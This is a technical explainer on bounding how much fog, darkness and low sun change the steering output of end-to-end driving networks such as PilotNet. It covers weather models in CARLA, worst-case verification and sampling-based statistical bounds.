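# Bounding how much weather and lighting change the output of end-to-end driving networks

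## What is being bounded

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that maps camera images directly to steering, other controls or a planned path. Conventional self-driving software divides that job among separate programs that find the lane and other cars, plan a path and turn the wheel. The end-to-end network does it in a single computation, which leaves engineers few intermediate results to inspect. Fog, rain, darkness and low sun change the pixel values the network receives from its camera, sometimes nearly all of them at once, even though the road stays where it was. A bound on their effect is an upper limit on how much the network's output can change as a result. Engineers get one either by running the network on many altered images and applying statistics, or by a calculation that covers a whole declared set of images. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and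 small networks.

### From pixels to steering

Much of this work copies or modifies PilotNet, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the original version, then called DAVE-2. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a picture from one front-facing camera and outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r. The team used 1/r instead of r because r is infinite when the car drives straight, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive).

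PilotNet's first layer rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers follow, in which each unit computes a weighted sum over a small window of the previous layer, and then three fully connected layers, in which each unit uses the whole previous layer. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function. The PilotNet variants in Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal's *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) use the common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. They take a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, and output one steering angle. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes later versions of PilotNet that output a desired trajectory instead of a steering command.

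Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's steering and a human driver's. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of driving by day and by night, in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, some of it with glare from a low sun. The network learns to ignore fog only as far as that helps it match the human on the foggy frames, and a condition that fills few frames contributes little to the average error. On a typical drive near the company's New Jersey office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The team still called for methods to verify the network's robustness.

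The usual test bed is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). The user sets the weather and time of day and sends steering commands from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). At launch, CARLA offered 18 combinations of two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather. It is useful here because it can render the same scene from the same camera position under different weather and lighting, which a real drive cannot do.

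Its creators also ran an early test of new weather. They trained a network to imitate human driving in four conditions (clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime just after rain), then drove it in two others, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset. On routes without traffic, it reached its destination in 84% of attempts in the new weather, against 86% in the familiar weather. In a town it had never seen, the figure fell to 40%. New weather therefore seems easier to handle than a new town, but neither of the new conditions was night or heavy fog, and completed trips are a coarse measure. With traffic, the completion rate fell only from 83% to 82% in the new weather, but the average distance between collisions with other cars fell from 3.26 km to 1.86 km. The network also strayed into the opposite lane less often. Since a success rate can hold steady while the steering changes a good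 deal, the quantity to bound has to be closer to the network's output.

### The output change

Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every picture a driving network might receive. Metamorphic testing, a software-testing method, avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs instead of comparing one output with a known answer. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know sin(i) can still check that sin(−i) = −sin(i). Similarly, a driving network should predict about the same direction for the same stretch of road on a fine day and a rainy one.

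This holds better for steering than for other controls, since a careful driver slows down in rain but follows the same bend. It stops holding once fog hides the lane completely, because the image then gives no basis for any steering command. A sensible range of fog therefore excludes fog that thick.

Write f for the network, x for the image of a scene in clear conditions, and T for a semantic transformation, meaning a change to the image that corresponds to a change in the world and leaves the correct driving action the same or nearly so. The strength s sets how strong the transformation is (a fog density, say), with T(x, 0) = x. The output change is

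$$\Delta(s) = f(T(x, s)) - f(x).$$

The tolerance τ is the largest output change that the engineer accepts as safe, so the requirement is |Δ(s)| ≤ τ. A tolerance of zero would be too strict, because a car can safely take the same bend at slightly different steering angles. *DeepTest* (2017), which describes a tool for testing driving networks on altered images, explains that a tight requirement raises false alarms and a permissive one misses real errors.

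The term subtracted in that formula, f(x), is the network's own answer on the clear image. It need not be the right answer; Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, call the clear frame a reference and not ground truth. Take a network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image. Its output change is zero in all weathers, and it leaves the road at the first bend. If y is the correct steering, then

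$$|f(T(x,s)) - y| \;\le\; |\Delta(s)| + |f(x) - y|,$$

so a bound on the output change limits the error in fog only when someone has separately limited the error in clear weather. The final criterion in *DeepTest* skips the subtraction and compares the steering on the altered image with the human label, allowing a squared error of up to λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, where the tester chooses λ. That catches the network that always drives straight on. It also mixes the damage done by the weather with mistakes that were there already.

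### Three claims about one foggy image

Suppose the clear image shows a gentle right-hand bend, the network steers 0.10 on CARLA's scale, and the tolerance is 0.02. Fog strength runs from 0 to 1. (The numbers in this example are invented.) "The network is robust to fog on this image" could then mean any of the following:

- Worst case: no strength between 0 and 1 gives an output change above 0.02.
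- Probabilistic: if one draws a fog strength at random, the chance of an output change above 0.02 is at most 1%.
- Average: the mean size of the output change over random strengths is below 0.02.

Two hypothetical networks show how these claims differ. Network A changes its steering by about 0.005 at almost every strength, but by up to 0.06 between 0.631 and 0.639. If strengths are drawn uniformly from the range, 0.8% of them fall in that band. The worst-case claim is therefore false for A, while the probabilistic and average claims are true, with a mean change of about 0.0054. Network B changes its steering by only 0.001 over nine tenths of the range and by 0.03 over the rest. Its mean change is lower, at 0.0039, because its changes are small over most of the range, but it exceeds the tolerance at 10% of strengths. In general, a mean of m guarantees only that the share of strengths with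 a change above τ is at most m/τ (Markov's inequality). For B this bound is 19.5%, which is too loose to be useful.

The worst-case claim implies the other two. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) define a score that covers both the worst-case and probabilistic claims. For a chosen share ρ, the score is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. Network A scores 0.06 at ρ = 0, which is the worst case, and 0.005 at ρ = 0.01. The score never rises as ρ grows. They studied the training of image classifiers, and they argue for ignoring a small share of perturbations because worst-case training overcompensates for a few rare ones and loses ordinary accuracy.

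That argument applies only partly to driving. A car entering a thickening fog bank passes through every fog strength on the way, including the band from 0.631 to 0.639, where consecutive frames fail together. These failures may also be too brief to matter, but that depends on how the car moves, not on the image.

Testing on a grid cannot establish the worst-case claim. A tester who tries every strength in steps of 0.01 finds no problem at 0.63 or 0.64 and misses A's bad band, which lies between them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about rotated images: even if a tester tries a million angles between 0° and 90°, a network that succeeds at 30° and 30.00009° could still fail at an angle in between.

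The probabilistic claim also has a weakness, because it depends on the distribution someone chooses for "at random". *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines the quantity as the probability of a failure when the input varies according to a specified distribution. Drawing strengths evenly from 0 to 1 is convenient, but if the fog on a particular coast road usually has a strength near 0.635, network A fails there most of the time and the 0.8% doesn't apply to that road. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where the distribution is unknown.

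### Failure probability and confidence

A sampled bound on the probabilistic claim involves two percentages. The failure probability p is the chance that a randomly drawn fog strength pushes the output change above the tolerance, and it depends on the network, the image and the distribution of fog. The confidence is the probability, over repeated sampling, that the test procedure yields a true bound.

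Suppose a tester draws 300 fog strengths, sees no failure, and reports that p is at most 1%. If p were above 1%, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 draws would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester's rule therefore gives a false report at most about one time in twenty, which is why the confidence is 95%. This figure is neither the share of fog the network handles nor the probability that the car is safe. Network A, whose p is 0.8%, would get through all 300 draws without failure about 9% of the time. The report would then be true, but the network would still fail in the bad band.

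More sampling can either tighten the bound or raise the confidence. If 1,000 samples produce no failures, they support "at most 1%" with confidence above 99.99%, or "at most 0.3%" with confidence of about 95%. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) estimated the safety of whole drives in CARLA in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, and used an error margin around the estimate as a third number. A calculated worst-case bound involves no sampling and so has no confidence level, but it is only as good as the set of images used to calculate it.

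### Why pixel-noise guarantees do not answer the question

Most work on guarantees for neural networks uses a different set of images, in which each pixel can change independently by up to a small amount ε. The question is whether the output can change anywhere in that set. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 8/255, about 0.03.

That set is too small for weather. A patch of sky at 0.8 by day may be at 0.05 by night, which takes an ε of 0.75. Raising ε to 0.75 doesn't work, because every pixel can then change by that much independently of its neighbours, and any pixel that started between 0.25 and 0.75 can take any value. For an image of a mid-grey road, the set includes the night scene, but also pure static and the same road repainted with a lane that bends the other way. That repainted road calls for different steering, so a valid worst-case bound over the set has to allow for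 it and is far too wide to be useful. Ghalan and colleagues make the same objection to wide pixel sets, that they contain images no camera can form.

This limit is well known in research on pixel noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attack with unlimited distortion should always succeed, because it can turn the input into a real example of another class. *RobustBench* (2020) accordingly uses only values of ε at which the true label should stay the same, and describes this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

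The two sets differ mostly in their number of free choices. A pixel-noise set around a PilotNet image has 39,600, one per input number. A fog family has only one, the strength, which moves all the pixels together along a single curve. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. They could certify ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger when they described changes such as hue or brightness by the changes' own parameters than when they converted the same changes into pixel limits.

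The work starts with describing fog, darkness or glare as a transformation with a declared range of strengths. An engineer can then sample strengths to bound the failure probability, compute a worst-case bound from the network's weights, or use randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with its average or median output over random transformations and gives a guarantee for the replacement. These methods all concern single images. On the road, each steering command moves the car, which changes the next image. Whole drives therefore need their own estimates, and the engineer must translate a limit on steering into a limit on how far the car drifts in its lane. The engineer must then account for conditions that the simulator cannot produce or gets wrong, and finally judge whether the bound supports using the system on the roads, in the weather and at the speeds for which it is meant.

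## Describing weather and lighting as a set of images

To bound the effect of fog on a driving network, researchers must first define the set of images that count as fog. Ghalan and colleagues require that a verifier, a program that computes worst-case bounds, can work with the set, and that the network responds to the images in the set as it does to the real condition. Engineers build such sets from formulas, image generators trained on weather data, pairs of simulator renders, or pairs of real photographs. Matching the network's response to real conditions is harder than satisfying the verifier.

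### Formulas for brightness, contrast and haze

The simplest descriptions apply one formula to every pixel. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a brightness change adds the same number b to each value, a contrast change stretches or squeezes the values around mid-grey by a factor a, and a gamma change raises each value to a power γ:

$$x' = x + b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + a\,(x - 0.5), \qquad x' = x^{\gamma}.$$

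A γ of 2 changes a bright pixel value of 0.8 to 0.64 and a dim one of 0.1 to 0.01, so shadows lose a much larger share of their light than highlights. Pure black and pure white do not change. The program clips results below 0 or above 1, much as a camera sensor saturates.

In the brightness and contrast formulas, each pixel value changes linearly with the strength, which verifiers handle well. Under gamma, each value changes nonlinearly, at a rate that depends on its starting value, so the image follows a curve. The verifier has to enclose that curve in a slightly larger set with straight sides.

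All three formulas map equal pixel values to equal pixel values, whatever the pixels show, so they cannot represent an ordinary night drive, where headlights light the tarmac just ahead of the car and leave the same tarmac dark further on. In the simulator images of Ghalan and colleagues, headlights brightened about a quarter of the pixels at night while the rest went darker. No choice of b, a or γ can brighten one patch of tarmac and darken another identical patch.

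Haze gets a similar formula. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, blend every pixel toward a single fog colour C:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C.$$

Here ε represents the density of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. For a given image, x and C are fixed, so the formula is linear in ε, the only unknown. Paterson and colleagues could therefore pass it directly to Marabou, an existing verifier for networks built from ReLUs and similar functions. They also tested contrast with x' = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Here ε is in the denominator, but substituting a = 1/(1 − ε) gives the contrast formula above.

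The test images were 32-by-32-pixel pictures of German speed-limit signs. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, fell behind a related network, at 98.4%, once ε passed about 0.7. On one sign, two networks had the same pixel-noise limit, 0.002, but it took haze of 0.451 to fool one and 0.225 to fool the other. So, at least for these small classifiers, how networks rank on pixel noise is a poor guide to how they rank on haze.

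One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze because every sign becomes the same blank image at ε = 1, and both convolutional networks happened to assign that image to this class. A driving network that outputs "straight on" for a blank frame would look equally robust on a straight road, which is another reason to leave out fog that hides the lane.

### Fog and distance

The haze formula fades everything by the same amount, but real fog hides distant things more than near ones. The standard optical model, known as Koschmieder's law, gives each pixel its own fade according to the distance d to whatever it shows:

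$$x' = x\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

The attenuation coefficient β, measured in inverse metres, sets the density of the fog, and A is the fog's brightness. The factor e^(−βd) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Fog scatters the rest, and light scattered in from elsewhere replaces it.

Weather reports give visibility, which has to be converted to β. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky has dropped to a fixed threshold. With a 2% threshold, β is 3.912 divided by the visibility, because e^(−3.912) is 0.02. A visibility of 50 m gives a β of about 0.078 per metre, so the share of light that arrives from an object 30 m away is e^(−0.078 × 30), or about 10%.

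In fog of brightness 0.8, lane paint with a pixel value of 0.9 on asphalt of 0.3 appears as 0.81 against 0.75 at 30 m, so the difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06. At 5 m, about 68% of the light gets through and the difference is still 0.41. If an engineer tunes the uniform haze formula to match the fog at 30 m (ε of about 0.90), it also hides the nearby lines, which a driver in that fog could see easily. Tuning it to match at 5 m leaves the far lines as clear as the near ones. Uniform haze is Koschmieder's law with everything in the scene at the same distance. That assumption is reasonable for a speed sign that fills the frame but poor for a road.

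Artificial fog datasets in this field use a 5% threshold instead, which makes β equal to 2.996 divided by the visibility. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses this threshold. At 50 m visibility, β is then 0.060, and 17% of the light from 30 m away reaches the camera instead of 10%. "50 m fog" can therefore refer to two noticeably different sets of images, so β should be reported with any bound, not just the visibility in metres.

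The declared ranges also vary. *SynFog* (2024) covers β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, or visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) goes up to 0.06, which it equates to a visibility of 50 m. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so *SynFog*'s range leaves out both the lightest and the densest fog.

Koschmieder's law needs the distance at every pixel. A simulator provides this exactly, but for photographs it has to be estimated. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, in five versions, each with a constant β. According to *SynFog*, the resulting images contain holes and discontinuities where the distance map is wrong. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* improved on them by using labelled outlines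 of cars and people to keep the edges between neighbouring objects sharp. A driving network could react to a false edge, and a bound computed on such images would count that reaction as an effect of fog.

The law in this form also requires fog to have the same density everywhere, but even simulators include more varied fog. CARLA's weather settings have separate values for the fog's density, the distance at which it starts and how quickly it falls off, and CARLA's *Weather.cpp* uses an Unreal Engine component for fog that thins out with height, so an engineer who wants to reproduce this fog with a single β has to fit that value.

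### Learned generators

No short formula describes how snow on a road or the sheen of a wet street changes an image. One alternative is to train a second neural network to make the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) calls such networks models of natural variation. They take a clear image and a few numbers, and return the same scene under altered conditions.

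Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used generators of this sort to define the set that a verifier has to cover. For a clear image x, the set is

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta \,\}.$$

G is the generator and z is a short list of numbers, the latent code. Two networks, μ and σ, centre and scale the code to suit the image. Each z within the radius δ yields one picture, so δ sets how much weather to allow. The verifier joins the generator to the front of the classifier and treats the two as a single network with input z. The possible values of z form a simple ball, even though the set of pictures may be very complicated.

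Wu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with learned changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur, and on small photographs, with learned brightness and fog. The guarantee covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from those real weather produces, and they acknowledge this limit. The theory they draw on shows that, with high probability, a well-trained generator has a code that produces an image close to the real altered one, but nobody has bounded how a driving network responds to the remaining difference. The radius δ is also hard to interpret because σ(x) rescales it for each image. A δ of 1 can mean light fog on one road and thick fog on another, and it doesn't convert to metres of visibility.

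A practical advantage of this approach is that when verification fails, the verifier can return an image that the classifier gets wrong. A person can then check whether the image shows believable fog, in which case the classifier is at fault, or a smear, in which case the generator needs more training.

Not every generator is fit for this use. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, set out the conditions in their framework, GCERT. One is independence: moving the latent code in the "fog" direction must change the fog and nothing else. The other is continuity, which they write as

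$$\tfrac{1}{C}\,d(z, z') \;\le\; d\big(G(z), G(z')\big) \;\le\; C\,d(z, z')$$

for some constant C, where d measures distance between codes or between images. The right-hand side prevents the picture from jumping when the code moves slightly, and the left-hand side prevents different codes from giving the same picture. Together with independence, this lets a straight segment of codes, from no fog to full fog, stand for all the pictures in between and no others. An ordinary generator offers no such assurance. When one moves between a picture and a copy rotated by 30°, Yuan and colleagues warn, a copy rotated by 90° may turn up on the way. The equivalent in weather would be a patch of snow halfway from clear to fog.

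If the verifier requires the exact set rather than an enclosure of it, the generator must also be piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces, like a ReLU network. Generators usually end in a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values in range, so Yuan and colleagues replace it with a pair of ReLUs that clips the values.

For weather, GCERT trains a separate generator for each style from two collections of photographs, such as sunny days and rainy days, which need not show the same places. A second generator turns rainy photographs back into sunny ones, and training penalises any difference between an original photograph and the version converted to the other weather and back. Yuan and colleagues regard independence as settled because each generator makes only one kind of weather. That seems optimistic for roads. If the rainy photographs also contain more traffic or come from different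 streets, nothing in the training distinguishes those differences from weather.

To enforce continuity, Yuan and colleagues add a training term that pulls the picture a fraction λ of the way along the segment toward the shortest path between the two end pictures. Measured in pixel values, that path is a cross-fade, a weighted average of the two images. Real fog doesn't thicken by cross-fading, as the next part shows, so the term may make the generator's intermediate weather less realistic. They ran 10,000 numerical checks on continuity for each kind of change, but covered only rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing because, they explain, the true intermediate image is hard to obtain for weather styles. They also exclude any change that the generator never saw in training, and leave it to users to retrain with the missing conditions. GCERT's results on driving networks belong with the other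 worst-case bounds.

### Two renders joined by a straight line

Ghalan and colleagues, at Western Michigan University, avoided formulas and generators altogether by rendering each scene twice in CARLA. At each of many camera positions along a route they rendered one clear frame and one frame in fog, at night or with low sun, then defined every strength in between as a blend:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

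Their smallest networks take a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Both renders are fixed, so s determines all 7,056 numbers and the verifier has only one unknown. Cropping and shrinking the images don't change this because both are linear, so blending two full-size renders and then shrinking the result gives the same image as shrinking them first and then blending. If s is outside the range from 0 to 1, pixel values could go past black or white.

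The image at s = 1, the end of the line, includes every effect the simulator models for the condition, such as fog that fades objects with distance and the pool of light from the headlights. It also includes effects that the condition's name doesn't suggest. "Low sun" was the strongest disturbance on one of the two test roads because, at that sun angle, the surrounding terrain put the whole road in shadow and there was no artificial light. A certificate for "low sun" from that road therefore covers a dark road but not sun shining into the lens.

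The images between the ends are a weaker point. Half-strength fog, in the physical sense, has half the β. If a share t of the light gets through full fog at some distance, then √t gets through fog of half the density. The midpoint blend averages the clear and foggy images, so it lets through (1 + t)/2, which is always at least as much. For 50 m visibility under the 2% threshold, the shares are:

| Distance to object | Full fog | Half the density | Midpoint blend |
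|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 68% | 82% | 84% |
| 10 m | 46% | 68% | 73% |
| 30 m | 10% | 31% | 55% |

The blend is nearly right close to the car but much too clear further away. No other point on the line matches half-density fog either, because s would have to be 0.55 at 5 m and 0.76 at 30 m, and the whole image has a single s. So the set that joins clear air to dense fog does not, strictly speaking, contain light fog.

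Blending has a similar problem with darkness. As the sun goes down, shadows lengthen and sweep across the road. In the blend, the shadows from the final render stay in place and darken while the daytime shadows fade, so the intermediate images don't match any moment of the evening.

These gaps matter because, for some of the networks that Ghalan and colleagues bounded, the largest steering error occurred at an intermediate s. A failure there shows that the network steers badly on a blended image, but not that it would do so in thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at intermediate strengths to future work.

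Rendering more than two densities would shrink the gap. An engineer could add a render at half density and join the three images with two straight lines. At 30 m, the midpoint of the line from clear to half density lets through 65% of the light, while fog at quarter density lets through 56%. This error is 9 percentage points, compared with 24 for the single line. The midpoint of the other line is off by only 3 points. Each line still has one unknown, so the method needs one extra render per camera position and roughly twice the computation.

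The method failed for rain. CARLA's rain has a random element that changes over time, and its documentation describes code that attaches a system of rain particles to each camera. Two renders of the same wet street from the same spot therefore have streaks in different places. A line from the clear frame to one of these renders contains only that render's arrangement of streaks, fading in, and misses every other arrangement. A tester who samples can draw a new pattern each time, but a worst-case bound would need a description of all the patterns at once. CARLA has separate settings for falling rain and for wetness, so it may be possible to bound the effect of a wet road surface alone.

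### Pairs of real photographs

Using real photographs avoids the question of whether the simulator draws fog correctly. The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) pairs each frame taken in bad weather with a view of the same scene in clear weather. Ghalan and colleagues considered joining the two images in each pair by a straight line in the same way, but rejected the idea because the images come from separate drives.

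If the car was 30 cm further left on the foggy day, the lane lines sit in slightly different places in the two photographs, and a blend of the two shows each line twice, both copies faint. Other traffic has moved as well. Worse, the correct steering differs between the photographs, since the car on the foggy day needs to move slightly right. The change is therefore no longer a semantic transformation. Even a network completely unaffected by fog would show an output change, and a worst-case bound would include it.

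Some real photographs have no matching image of the same scene in clear weather. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, for example, came with 101 real foggy road scenes, which can be used to test a network in fog but can't provide a clear-weather image to start from. Real images are better used as a standard for checking the other three kinds of set.

### Checking the response before bounding anything

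Ghalan and colleagues first tried the fog formula, fitting Koschmieder's law to CARLA's fog. Over the road part of the image, the formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the rendered images (R² = 0.848), which is respectable by the usual standard for such fits. However, the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they dropped the formula. Formulas for night failed in the same way. They report this briefly, without steering figures, and only for one simulator and their own networks, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

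A formula with an R² of 0.848 can still have large errors. On the usual definition, the typical error per pixel is the square root of 0.152, or 39%, of the spread in pixel values. The score also weights every pixel equally, while steering may depend mostly on a few hundred pixels of lane paint. A formula can therefore score well by matching thousands of pixels of grey tarmac and still get the paint wrong. Here the error made the fog look more dangerous than it was, so using a bound computed from the formula could have led to a sound network being rejected. An error in the other direction would be worse, because a network that fails in the real condition could then be approved, and the fit score would not reveal the problem.

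The remedy is to compare outputs as well as pictures. At a sample of camera positions, an engineer runs the network on the clear frame, on the modelled condition, and on a rendered or real frame of the same condition from the same position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the steering is 0.100 on the clear frame, 0.106 in rendered fog and 0.150 in the formula's fog, with the tolerance at 0.02 as before. The true output change is 0.006, which is inside the tolerance, but the formula gives 0.050, two and a half times the tolerance. A bound computed from that formula would not be useful, even if the computation were correct. The engineer should look at the worst positions as well as the average, since errors to the left and to the right cancel in an average.

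The straight-line blend is identical to the renders at both ends, so this comparison is only useful in between. The engineer renders fog at several intermediate densities and checks whether the network's steering on each render falls within the range of its steering along the blend at that position. If it falls outside, a worst-case bound over the blend isn't guaranteed to cover that density of fog. If it falls inside at every density tried, that is evidence for the blend but doesn't prove that the same holds at other densities.

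The same check applies to image filters in software testing. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) used the Automold package to add rain and fog to driving images, and counted the network as correct when its steering stayed within a threshold of the original. A larger change in steering could come from the rain or from the filter, and only a comparison with rendered or real rain can distinguish the two.

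When real photographs are the standard, differences in viewpoint again affect the comparison. One way to remove most of this effect is to subtract the correct steering for each photograph from the network's steering and compare the resulting errors, so that a car 30 cm to the left is judged against the correct steering for its own position. Another is to keep the camera in one place while the weather changes. Either way, the result applies only to the network tested, because retraining can change which pixels the steering depends on. A fog model that passed with one version of a network needs checking again with the next.

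## Sampling images to bound the chance of a large steering change

Once an engineer has a weather model that the network responds to as it would to real weather, the most direct way to get a bound is to alter the image at random many times, run the network on every version, and count how often the steering changes too much. This requires the network's outputs but not its weights, so it works for a network of any size or design. The result bounds the probability of a large steering change, with a stated confidence, but does not bound the worst case.

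### The procedure

For a single clear image x, the engineer works in this order:

1. Fix the tolerance τ, the failure probability to demonstrate, and the confidence.
2. Write down the distribution of strengths, such as fog strength uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Work out the number of samples n.
4. Draw n strengths independently, alter the image with each one, and run the network on the results.
5. Count the samples k whose output change exceeds τ, and compute an upper limit on the failure probability p from k and n.

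On the gentle bend from the earlier example, the network steers 0.10 in clear air and the tolerance is 0.02. A foggy version of the image that produces 0.113 passes, and one that produces 0.123 fails. All the randomness comes from the strengths, because the network always gives the same output for the same image.

If the weather model is a linear blend between two renders, each new sample takes only a little arithmetic per pixel, so generating thousands is fast. Rendering every sample from scratch is slower but can include rain, which the blend cannot represent. The failure probability then covers both the amount of rain and the random positions of the drops.

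### A margin of error that holds for any network

The observed share of failures, p̂ = k/n, estimates the true failure probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, also known as the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, limits how often the estimate misses by more than a margin t:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > t\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

It follows from Markov's inequality. Let Z be 1 when a sample fails and 0 when it passes, so that Z has mean p. For any positive number λ, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of λ times the summed errors gives

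$$P(\hat p - p \ge t) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n t}\,\Big(E\big[e^{\lambda(Z-p)}\big]\Big)^n \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The power of n appears because the samples are independent, so the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. The last step uses a standard bound for any quantity that stays within an interval of length 1. Choosing λ = 4t minimizes the right-hand side, giving e^(−2nt²), and the factor of 2 covers errors in the other direction.

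Let g be the accepted chance of a false bound, so 95% confidence means g = 0.05. Setting 2e^(−2nt²) equal to g and solving for n gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/g)}{2t^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, ln(2/g) is 3.689. A margin of 0.05 needs 3.689/0.005, or 738 samples. A margin of 0.01 is five times smaller and needs 18,445 samples, about 25 times as many. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use ln(1/g) instead, which reduces the number of samples for a margin of 0.01 to 14,979.

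Neither p nor the number of weather settings appears in the formula, so varying fog, sun height and road wetness together takes no more samples than varying fog alone. This generality makes the bound loose when failures are rare, which is the case that matters for driving. If none of 738 samples fails, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability at 5%, while a direct calculation from the same samples bounds it at 0.4%.

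### When few samples fail, or none

The direct calculation asks how likely the observed count would be at each possible value of p. For a clean run, one without failures, this is the argument behind the earlier 300-draw example: (1 − p)ⁿ has to be at most g. Solving for n gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln g}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With g = 0.05, a limit of 1% takes 299 samples and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. At this confidence, n samples with no large steering change give a limit of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

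A few failures do not spoil the test, but they raise the limit. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the upper limit is the value p_U at which a count of k or lower would turn up only a fraction g of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = g.$$

This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit, and statistics packages solve the equation numerically. Network A, the invented network that fails in one narrow band of fog strengths, has a failure probability of 0.8%, so it fails about eight times in 1,000 samples. Eight failures give an upper limit of 1.44%, while the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.7% on the same data. A tester who also wants a lower limit allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and the interval runs from 0.35% to 1.57%.

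A test that allows one failure needs 473 samples to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 1%. Allowing two failures takes 628 samples, and allowing three takes 773. Before drawing any samples, the tester must choose how many failures to allow.

The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors does not work when the tester sees no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value p = 0, however few samples the tester drew. The exact limit and Hoeffding's inequality hold at every sample size. The exact limit is slightly conservative. Because the number of failures is always a whole number, the true confidence is usually a little above 95%.

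### The largest change in the sample

A tester can also report the largest output change without choosing a tolerance first. Suppose the largest change among 299 samples is 0.014. Let q be the 99th percentile, the size of change that only 1% of strengths exceed. Each sample falls below q with probability 0.99, so all 299 fall below it with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the largest change reached q, and so that at most 1% of strengths change the steering by more than 0.014.

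The largest sampled change does not bound the maximum. In the roughly 9% of tests that network A passes without a failure, the largest sampled change is about 0.005. This correctly bounds the 99th percentile, but A's true maximum is twelve times higher. If the band of conditions where A fails were a hundred times narrower, about 98% of tests would miss it.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, distinguish a worst-case safety level from a level that the network meets with probability at least 1 − ε. The two coincide at ε = 0, as in the score of Robey and colleagues. But in the formula for clean samples, n grows without limit as p goes to zero, so no finite random sample can establish the worst-case level without some further fact about the network.

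*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a software toolbox that implements both kinds of sampled bound. One of its rules uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which has the same sample formula as Hoeffding's but limits the error of the whole distribution curve at once. At a confidence of 0.999, a margin of 0.1 takes 381 samples and a margin of 0.01 takes 38,005. Because the margin holds for every tolerance together, the tester may pick the tolerance after looking at the results.

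They tried the 381-sample rule on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway, steered by a network that estimates the aircraft's position from a wing camera. Random noise corrupted every pixel of the image. Each sample was a complete run, and the 381 runs took two hours. The aircraft started 5 m off the centreline and had to be within 1 m of it after 100 m in at least 90% of runs. It failed, and the toolbox computed that the limit would have to be 0.9 m wider under the DKW rule.

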